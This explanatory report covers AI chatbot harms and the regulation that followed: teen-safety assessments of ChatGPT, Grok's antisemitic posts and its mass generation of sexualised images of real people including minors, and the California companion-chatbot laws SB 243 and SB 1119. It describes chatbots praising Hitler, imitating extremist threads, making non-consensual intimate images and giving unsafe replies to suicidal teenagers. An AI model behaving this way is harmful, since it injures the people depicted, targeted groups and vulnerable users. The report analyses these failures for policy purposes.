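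ChatGPT for Teens had a fault in its own parental alert feature. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alerts reached the parents. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a parent might hear nothing about a first crisis. The assessment also found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, though it did refuse explicit sexual role-play. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

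The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October 2026. Its homepage lists Claude as a moderate risk, based on tests from early that year. Samaa TV reported that older reviews by Common Sense Media had rated Meta AI and Character.AI unacceptable risks, ChatGPT a moderate risk and Claude a minimal one. The newer, higher risk ratings for ChatGPT and Claude may reflect stricter tests as much as worse products. The comparison of ChatGPT before and after the launch of its teen version is more reliable, because the testers used the same prompts both times. They found that some protections had worsened.

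Common Sense Media disclosed that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the institute. The institute says it keeps full control of its results, and its poor rating for ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI's funding did not secure a favourable one. Liao's team, which has a different sponsor, also found Claude safer than most.

### Why nobody knows how many deaths chatbots have caused

The number of lawsuits against a company is a poor measure of how dangerous its chatbot is. A family can sue only if it learns about the conversations and finds a lawyer, and lawyers usually prefer defendants that can pay. A popular chatbot will attract more lawsuits than an obscure one with the same risk per user. Lawsuit counts also leave out the cases in which a chatbot persuaded someone to seek help.

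Prompt tests use deliberately difficult scenarios, so their failure rates do not apply to everyday use. A harmful reply does not always lead to harm, so multiplying a failure rate by OpenAI's estimate of users who show signs of suicidal planning would not give a number of deaths. Common Sense Media says its 2025 assessment did not measure real-world effects on teenagers' mental health.

*Beyond Simulations* describes a test in which four models, including a mental-health chatbot called Ash, were asked RAND's 30 questions. It also reports on 20,000 real conversations. Records of real conversations can show how often people raise suicide and what replies they get, but finding out what happened to those people afterwards requires other data.

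Coroners and police could begin by recording whether a person who died by suicide had discussed it with a chatbot, and which one. In the United States, the National Violent Death Reporting System already collects the circumstances of suicides from death certificates and from coroners' and police reports. Such a count would include people who would have died anyway, so researchers would also have to compare the conversations of people who died with those of similar people who did not. For this they would use companies' records of age, hours of use and model version.

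A company could produce stronger evidence by introducing a safeguard to randomly chosen accounts first and comparing them with the rest. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens gradually, which might have allowed such a comparison if the early accounts had been chosen at random. Even then, the comparison would be difficult because suicides are rare. The recent rate among Americans aged 15 to 19 is about 10 per 100,000 each year. At that rate, two groups of a million teenagers would have about 100 suicides each in a year, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20. If the safeguard prevented one suicide in ten, researchers would need roughly 15 million teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect within a year.

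Researchers could use smaller groups if they measured something more common, such as hospital treatment for self-harm. They would need the companies' cooperation to link hospital records to chatbot use, and Character.AI would not let even Garcia see her son's last messages.

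## Grok's two scandals: antisemitic posts and sexualised images

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine wrote to their chatbots in private, but Grok answers users publicly from an account on X, so anyone could read and count its worst replies. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and from late December it turned photographs of real people into sexualised images. Critics blamed xAI both times, so the focus on one company cannot by itself explain why only the images led to a new general rule.

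### The posts of July 2025

Musk had said he wanted a less "politically correct" chatbot, and on 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, according to *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025). Within days Grok posted about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood, repeated antisemitic memes, expressed support for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were inclined to spread hatred online, according to an AFP report carried by Israel National News.

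xAI published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that helped to determine Grok's instructions on X. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to abandon. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, when the company took the chatbot offline.

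The old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Under such instructions, Grok would imitate a thread of antisemitic jokes. xAI called the episode an isolated incident and said the underlying model was not at fault.

That account may be incomplete. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users, which could also be a fault of the model. xAI had also told Grok, in instructions published a few days earlier, not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, and it deleted that line on 8 July. Measuring how much each instruction contributed would require running the same conversations with and without it, and xAI has not published such a test.

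July's failure was the second of its kind in two months. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot bad instructions in them, but it helps little if other code adds unpublished instructions, which is roughly what happened in July if xAI's explanation is right.

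### What followed the posts

xAI deleted some of the posts and apologised on 12 July. It said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, and it published the new prompt. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland turned to the European Commission over offensive comments about Polish politicians, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. In Washington, members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk asking for an explanation.

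The antisemitic posts evidently did not disqualify xAI from government work. On 14 July, two days after the apology, the US Department of Defense awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling, so the award did not endorse Grok in particular.

None of these steps bound any other company, and no country is known to have adopted a general rule on hateful chatbot replies because of the posts. President Trump signed an order later that month requiring federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" language models, but it was aimed at what the administration called "woke AI". The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry that September concerned risks to children rather than hateful replies.

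### Was the fault Grok's alone?

The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published a comparison of six companies' models on 28 January 2026. Human and AI evaluators marked more than 25,000 chats across 37 topics (ADL, 2026). A model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower if it complied, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*.

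| Model | Developer | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 80 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | Google | 49 |
| Llama | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

Grok came last of the six models in the ADL's test, but Meta's Llama scored only ten points more than Grok and 49 fewer than Claude. A rule strict enough to address Grok's weaknesses in this test would probably have applied to Llama too. The ADL judged that all six needed improvement. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that they recognised old tropes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, more reliably than extremist theories or hostility to Zionism.

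The ADL ran its tests between August and October 2025, according to Particle News' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*. By then, xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the antisemitic posts, so Grok's low score suggests that they were not the only problem.

The ADL's test, however, measured how the models responded when testers gave them antisemitic and extremist material, whereas in July Grok had spread such material to a large audience on a social network. None of the other five companies faced a comparable scandal that summer. The ranking also depends partly on the ADL's view of when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic, which many people dispute. The comparison is good evidence that rivals shared a weakness in answering antisemitic requests, but not that their chatbots would have behaved as Grok did in July.

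### The sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many users asked Grok to undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

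Two estimates of the scale appeared the following week. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in 11 days. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised images of adults or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of all 4.6 million would be about 3 million.

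The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, or one every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That figure must rest on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and the AI-assisted sorting may have added other errors. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, which goes further than the evidence because not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

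xAI could not plausibly call these images the result of a stray instruction, since editing photographs was the feature's purpose. According to reporting that Vergnolle cites, Grok's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, in order to move fast and offer edgier content. X itself had told the Commission in a risk report that the spread of child abuse material was a "low risk item".

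Wired reported in December 2025, just before the scandal, that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Small "nudification" apps, made to undress people in photographs, had existed for years. Grok differed in that the same company ran the image generator and the social network, so a user could make an image of a stranger and publish it in one step.

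### Investigations, blocks and lawsuits

Governments reacted much more forcefully than they had in July:

- Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards.
- In Britain, Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, started another, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.
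- The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. Ireland's data-protection authority began its own inquiry in February.
- French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris office in February. They later said they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.
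- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI two days later to stop creating and distributing such images.

People in the images sued as well. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her. Other plaintiffs accuse the company of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails".

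The investigations had produced few results by December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, with no provisional decision. Ofcom had discovered that accounts of unverified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a flaw not directly connected to the reports about Grok. The company fixed it at once, and Ofcom then dropped that part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

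The Commission had not reached a decision on Grok by 3 December either. It had fined X €120 million in late 2025, before the images appeared, for breaching transparency rules. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches in July 2026, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has since announced it will support Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. A penalty over Grok would probably face the same opposition.

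Grok's standalone app reportedly still generated images undressing real people after X had restricted its own feature. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Ofcom could investigate X for spreading a Grok image, but not xAI for generating the same image in a private conversation. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography, and it did not cover the way the standalone Grok app made illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

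### How the EU ban came about

When the scandal broke, the EU was already considering a bill to which lawmakers could add a ban on sexual images. Six weeks earlier, on 19 November 2025, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act that mainly postponed and simplified companies' duties. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) includes a summary of the original proposal, which lists new deadlines, rules on bias and lighter paperwork, but no such ban.

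At first it seemed the scandal might not change the bill. The Commission described what Grok had done as illegal under existing rules, and the members of the European Parliament leading work on the bill left a ban on nudification apps out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Other members wanted the AI Act to name these apps.

France and Spain pushed for a ban among the national governments. Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole bill without one, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Cyprus, which chaired the governments' negotiations, put a ban into the final draft of their position, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. The governments agreed on that position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary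 committees backed a similar ban five days later.

The European Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. Members were voting on the whole package, including the delays for high-risk AI systems, so the result does not measure support for the ban. The law took effect on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

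The official text supports a link between the ban and Grok only indirectly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the ban by the "deployment and widespread use" of systems that generate such material since the AI Act was adopted in 2024. It calls nudification apps an urgent problem but does not mention Grok in that explanation. The sequence of drafts is stronger evidence, because the scandal came between the November draft, which had no ban, and the March draft, which had one. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen a gap in the law and saw the Omnibus as a chance to fill it.

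Even before the scandal, the AI Act required the Commission to review its list of banned practices, and a review due in August 2025 was running late. That review might eventually have led to a ban. Without the Grok scandal, though, four governments would have had much less reason to hold up a bill that business wanted.

### What the ban covers

This amendment was the first to target the AI systems themselves, according to The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026), whereas earlier European laws punished people who made or shared sexual images without consent. It bars companies from offering systems in the EU that are intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

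The ban also applies to a general-purpose system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using it and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. The law's suggested measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards must match the state of the art, so one company's improvements can raise the standard for its rivals. They must also demonstrably work against foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the provider must correct misuse that people report.

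The ban applies to a two-person app business as well as to xAI or Google, and to the standalone Grok as well as the version inside X. Businesses and other organisations that use an AI system break the law only if they use it to make the prohibited material. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices.

Many of the images that caused the outcry may still fall outside the ban. For images of adults, it covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, and it expressly excludes partly nude images that show neither. A picture that Grok had altered to put a woman in an ordinary bikini would usually be lawful under this provision, though it might violate privacy law or a platform's rules. The CCDH's figure of 3 million is therefore not an estimate of how many images the ban would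 have prevented.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new provision when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act vigorously. That is a fair question for X, but the Act's duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so even strict enforcement would not reach a small nudification app.

### Laws already under way in Britain and the United States

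Britain and the United States had begun work on image abuse well before anyone blamed Grok. In Britain the scandal mostly made the government move faster. Parliament had made it an offence in June 2025 to create intimate images of adults without consent, but the law was not yet in force when Grok's images appeared, and ministers brought it into force in February 2026. They had also announced a ban on nudification tools on 18 December 2025, 11 days before the surge of sexualised images on X.

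Ofcom's new measures against non-consensual intimate images have a similar history. The regulator consulted on them in June 2025, said in February 2026 that it would speed up its decision, and confirmed them in May, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026). Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to prepare.

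The measures rely on hash-matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of a known image and compares new uploads with it. This works well against images that are uploaded repeatedly, but an image Grok has just made has no fingerprint on file, so its first upload gets through.

| Measure | Position before the scandal | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification systems | Absent from the November 2025 proposal | Governments and Parliament added it in March 2026; applies since 2 December 2026 |
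| British offence of creating intimate images | Passed in June 2025, not in force | In force from February 2026 |
| British ban on nudification tools | Government announced it in December 2025 | Ministers said in January 2026 that they would add it to a crime bill |
| Ofcom's hash-matching measures | Consultation in June 2025 | Ofcom sped up its decision and confirmed them in May 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Signed in May 2025 | Removal duty began on schedule in May 2026 |
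| US DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate in 2024 but not the House | Passed the Senate again in January 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Congress passed it eight months before the image scandal, so it was not a response to Grok. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people responsible for such images. Its sponsors cited Grok when the Senate passed it again, but the text was already largely written, and in January the House still had to approve it.

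ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* points out that the American and Ofcom measures deal with images already posted, while the EU ban addresses the systems that make them. The EU ban is thus the clearest case of a new general rule that grew out of the scandal, and it puts the most responsibility on AI companies.

### Why the images led to a law and the posts did not

A woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself can describe the harm to legislators and sue the company. Most of the antisemitic posts insulted Jews as a group, and American law seldom lets one member of a large group sue over an insult to all of them. Even in July, the governments that acted did so after Grok had insulted particular people (Turkey's president and Polish politicians). But having an identifiable victim was not enough to bring about a law, since none followed when Grok posted violent sexual fantasies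 that same week about Will Stancil, a Minnesota political commentator who publicly considered suing. The images had far more victims, many of them children.

Legislators could also extend existing criminal law to the images. The Omnibus cites a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and a 2024 directive on violence against women, and describes the ban as consistent with both. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the EU has required its members to punish public incitement to racial hatred since 2008, and nobody extended that law to chatbot makers. In November 2025, French prosecutors added Holocaust denial by Grok to their investigation of X under an existing offence. An existing offence can even weaken the case for a new rule, as the Commission's first reaction to the images showed.

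Free-speech protection is a stronger explanation in the United States than in Europe. The First Amendment protects most hateful opinion but not child sexual abuse material. Judge Conway had left open in Garcia's case whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, so a law against hateful replies would have faced a long and uncertain court challenge. In Europe, Ofcom already presses X over illegal hate content, and in October 2026 it was still concerned even though X had met agreed targets for reviewing users' reports faster. Those targets concern what people post on X, but European legislators were just as free to regulate what a chatbot writes.

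They felt obliged to defend the image ban against free-speech objections, and argued that it is narrow because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent. It is hard to think of an equally narrow test for antisemitism. A regulator can usually see whether an image exposes someone's body, but would have to settle a political dispute to decide when a reply about Zionism is hateful.

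Nudification apps are also easy to ban because they have few other uses. San Francisco's city attorney had sued the operators of several nudification websites in August 2024. Going by the ADL's results, a ban on chatbots that sometimes give antisemitic answers would threaten every major assistant. But Grok was a general-purpose assistant too, and EU legislators included it in their ban by asking whether the harm was foreseeable and the safeguards adequate. They could apply the same test to chatbots that praise Hitler. Having a recognisable product to target probably helped campaigners get a ban onto the agenda more than it determined what the final text could cover.

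Timing may have mattered more than any of these differences. When Grok produced the antisemitic posts in July 2025, no bill to amend the AI Act was before the European Parliament. By the time the Commission proposed one that November, xAI had long since removed the posts and apologised, and it could describe the 16-hour failure as an accident. The sexualised images appeared while the bill was under consideration and governments could block it. They also kept appearing after xAI had promised to stop them, so it was hard to argue that the company had solved the problem on its own.

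## How the deaths of teenagers led to California's companion-chatbot laws

California's first companion-chatbot bill followed the death its supporters cited, whereas EU legislators were already working on a bill to which they could add a ban when Grok's sexualised images appeared. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over that death, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which legislators had named after Adam Raine. The dates and the name suggest that the two deaths led to the laws, but legislators can also link a well-known death to a bill they would have written anyway.

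### Signs that an incident caused a law

Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. An incident cannot have prompted a bill that legislators introduced before the incident became public, though it may still have changed the bill's text or won it votes. Sponsors' explanations are easy to find but not very reliable, because sponsors naturally choose the most moving example. Testimony from a victim's family proves that legislators heard about the case, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

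The text of the law is better evidence of a case's influence. If the law's requirements match specific failures that a family alleged, and especially if the wording changed soon after the allegations became public, the case probably influenced what legislators wrote. If a similar bill was already moving through the legislature before the incident, the incident is less likely to have caused the law, since legislators might have passed something similar anyway.

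### The Setzer case and the first bill

There is good evidence that Sewell Setzer's death influenced SB 243. *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's first committee hearing in April, quotes Padilla as saying that a Florida teenager's death made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

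Legislators considered other cases besides hers. The April analysis also describes the Texas boy whose parents had sued Character.AI, and later analyses add a Belgian father whose suicide after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza made the news in 2023. The Belgian case involved an adult and a different company, which may help explain why Padilla's bill protected users of all ages and applied to every operator.

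Some of the bill addressed concerns that predated Garcia's lawsuit. Its original text required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Apps had used these techniques for years, and California had passed a law on addictive social media feeds in 2024. The committee's analysts also quoted an August 2024 article, published two months before Garcia sued, warning that AI companions could be extremely addictive.

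By April 2025 the Assembly was also considering AB 1064, in which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed wider rules on AI products for children than Padilla's bill did. New York enacted a companion-chatbot law the same year with similar transparency and safety provisions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes. These efforts began after Garcia's suit made national news, so the same publicity may have encouraged all of them, which weakens them as evidence against the Setzer case as a cause.

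The Setzer case was probably the main reason a chatbot bill was introduced in early 2025, and it was a likely source of the bill's provisions on suicide. The limits on engagement techniques came more from the long debate about social media, and were later dropped from the bill.

### What SB 243 requires

The enacted text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This includes displaying human characteristics and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The definition excludes some products. An operator is anyone who makes a companion-chatbot platform available to a user in California.

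For all users, an operator must:

- state clearly that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human;
- maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline, and publish details of the protocol;
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

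An operator without a suicide protocol may not let its chatbot talk to users at all. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- disclose that the user is interacting with AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours in a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

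From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users, and the office must publish the data. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

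A low number of referrals could mean that few of an operator's users were suicidal or that its software failed to recognise those who were. Padilla's earlier drafts would have required operators to report more useful figures: how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself.

Garcia said in a statement, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office after the signing, that the law would keep companion chatbots from discussing suicide with children or vulnerable people. But SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing harmful content, and an operator might comply even if its chatbot sometimes produces such content. The referral is also the easiest part of a safe response. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested differed mainly in how they behaved after a user refused help, and SB 243 has no specific rule for that stage.

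### Garcia's allegations beside the clauses

The table compares the main failures that Garcia alleged with the text that Newsom signed.

| Alleged failure at Character.AI | What SB 243 provides | Does a clause address it? |
|---|---|---|
| The app never told Sewell to talk to a human being when he wrote about suicide | A suicide protocol with referral to a crisis service | Yes |
| Designers gave the characters human mannerisms | Notices that the chatbot is artificial | Yes |
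| A character engaged in sexual role-play with a minor | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct sexual instructions | Partly: written role-play may escape |
| The company marketed the app as safe for children of 12 and over | A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Partly |
| The app lacked age checks | Extra duties only if the operator knows that the user is a minor | **No clause** |
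| The app had no means of alerting an adult | Nothing | **No clause** |
| A character presented itself as a romantic partner | Nothing beyond the notices | **No clause** |
| A character posed as a licensed psychotherapist | Nothing beyond the notices | **No clause** |
| Detailed memory and constant approval kept children talking | Nothing; early drafts limited engagement techniques | **No clause** |

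SB 243 closely matches Garcia's account of the crisis itself, but it does little about the months of conversation before it, which were the main subject of her lawsuit. The notices may not have mattered much in a case like Sewell's, because a person can know that a companion is software and still become attached to it.

Because operators don't have to check users' ages, the other protections for children are weaker. The requirement to send break reminders covers only users the operator knows are minors, so an operator that never asks users their age may have to send reminders to very few people.

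### What the bill lost in September 2025

SB 243 was considerably stricter in July 2025 than after its amendment on 4 September. California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an Assembly analysis of the July version, lists the limits on engagement techniques, a reminder to every user at least every three hours, and regular independent audits with public summaries. The September amendments removed the limits and the audits, restricted the three-hour reminders to known minors, exempted more products and delayed the reports until 2027. Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the final analysis by state Senate staff, says the Assembly "significantly" narrowed the requirements.

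TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, had led a coalition against the bill. In the analysis of the July version, the coalition objected to the definition, to private lawsuits, and to the cost of notices, reports and audits for general-purpose models. The California Legislature's analysis of the September version repeats the first two objections but omits the third, much of which the amendments had evidently addressed. Padilla kept the right to sue, although the coalition argued that a technical fault in a three-hour reminder could expose a company to liability.

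Lobbying may be only part of the explanation, because a stricter bill was also more likely to fail in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that both the limits on engagement techniques and the suicide protocol regulated speech based on its content. American courts uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. The group accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling purpose but considered the word "protocol" too vague. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had noted that courts had blocked two of California's laws meant to protect children online.

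The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, withdrew its support over the September amendments. It objected to the weaker notices, the new exemptions, the loss of independent audits and the long wait for reports. In its letter, the group also criticised the requirement that an operator know a user's age, which it said companies could easily ignore. It concluded that the bill had become "little more than value signaling" and might give parents a false sense of protection.

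Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics had supported the bill in April, but neither appears on the final list of supporters from 10 September. Common Sense Media's head later dismissed the law, which suggests the group had lost interest in it. The pediatricians' reasons are less certain.

The final list of supporters is a poor guide to opinion on the amended bill. It includes the California State Association of Psychiatrists, but in the letter that Senate staff quoted, the association praised a duty to report suicidal thoughts detected among minors. The amendments had replaced that duty with a count of referrals. The staff also reprinted the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to the limits on engagement techniques, which were no longer in the bill.

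### The Raine suit and the bill that Newsom vetoed

The Senate had already passed SB 243 when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, so the suit did not prompt Padilla to write the bill, but he used it to argue for passage. That month, he wrote to every member of the Legislature about Adam's death. Assembly analysts added one sentence about the case to their account of the bill, while Padilla's own statement still cited only the Florida death.

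The bill's text became weaker nine days after the Raine suit, which suggests that the suit did not give the bill's supporters much more power. One change, however, made it stricter. The July version required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed, while the final law requires one for "preventing the production" of suicide and self-harm content. The Raine case may have prompted this change, because the newer wording applies to what the chatbot writes and the Raines had alleged that ChatGPT supplied harmful material, but the change would also fit Garcia's case.

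The Senate approved the bill by 28 to 5 in June and by 33 to 3 in its final vote. The Assembly's final vote was 59 to 1. The Raine case may have won over some legislators, but the votes do not establish this, because the industry's success in narrowing the bill could have had the same effect.

The Raines themselves were campaigning for Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. Wolffe, in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*, reported that parents and safety advocates had spent weeks urging Newsom to approve it. AB 1064 would have prohibited operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. According to Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), this included:

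- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision;
- engaging in sexually explicit conversation;
- putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety.

Bauer-Kahan had narrowed this bill too, with amendments on 5 September that removed whistleblower protections and limits on training AI with children's data, and confined the bill to companion chatbots. The industry coalition still opposed it, calling its definitions vague.

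Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally stop minors from using such products altogether, and that teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely.

Later evidence gives his first point some support. Every chatbot that Mock and colleagues tested in 2026 failed some of their safety criteria. An operator would have struggled to show that its chatbot was incapable of such conduct, and might have excluded minors to be safe. But a court might have read "foreseeably" less strictly, and some of the bill's supporters would have welcomed keeping children off companion apps. Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from its open-ended chat.

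So in 2025 the case against OpenAI had little visible effect on the law that passed, and the bill that the Raines wanted failed.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he promised to work on a new bill the following year that would build on SB 243. Before the Legislature produced one, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media had been one of AB 1064's main supporters, and OpenAI was defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit at the time.

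California voters can adopt a law directly if enough of them sign a petition to put it on the ballot. The Legislature usually cannot amend such a law without voter approval, unless the measure itself allows it. A company that helps write a successful measure can therefore make its preferred rules harder for the Legislature to tighten later. Child-safety advocates, civil-society groups and technology-policy organisations criticised both the proposal's text and the decision to bypass the Legislature, and the proposal's backers halted the effort.

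Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026), less than six weeks after Character.AI and Google told the court that they had settled with Garcia. Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks sponsored a parallel Assembly bill, and the committee's analysts describe both bills as attempts to build on the framework in the abandoned ballot measure.

The threat of a ballot measure may also have made a bill more attractive to businesses. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter, an industry coalition opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed that it kept the debate in the Legislature.

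The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

### What SB 1119 requires

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but operators can no longer avoid their duties by not knowing a user's age. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators can either determine users' ages, chiefly from information that phone systems and app stores must supply under a 2025 law, or give every user the protections meant for children.

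An operator that allows children to use its companion chatbots must limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day in total. It must also turn off push notifications and "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

The time limits would affect heavy users most. The daily limit would have cut Adam's alleged use of ChatGPT by almost half. But the limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one company's chatbot can continue on another's.

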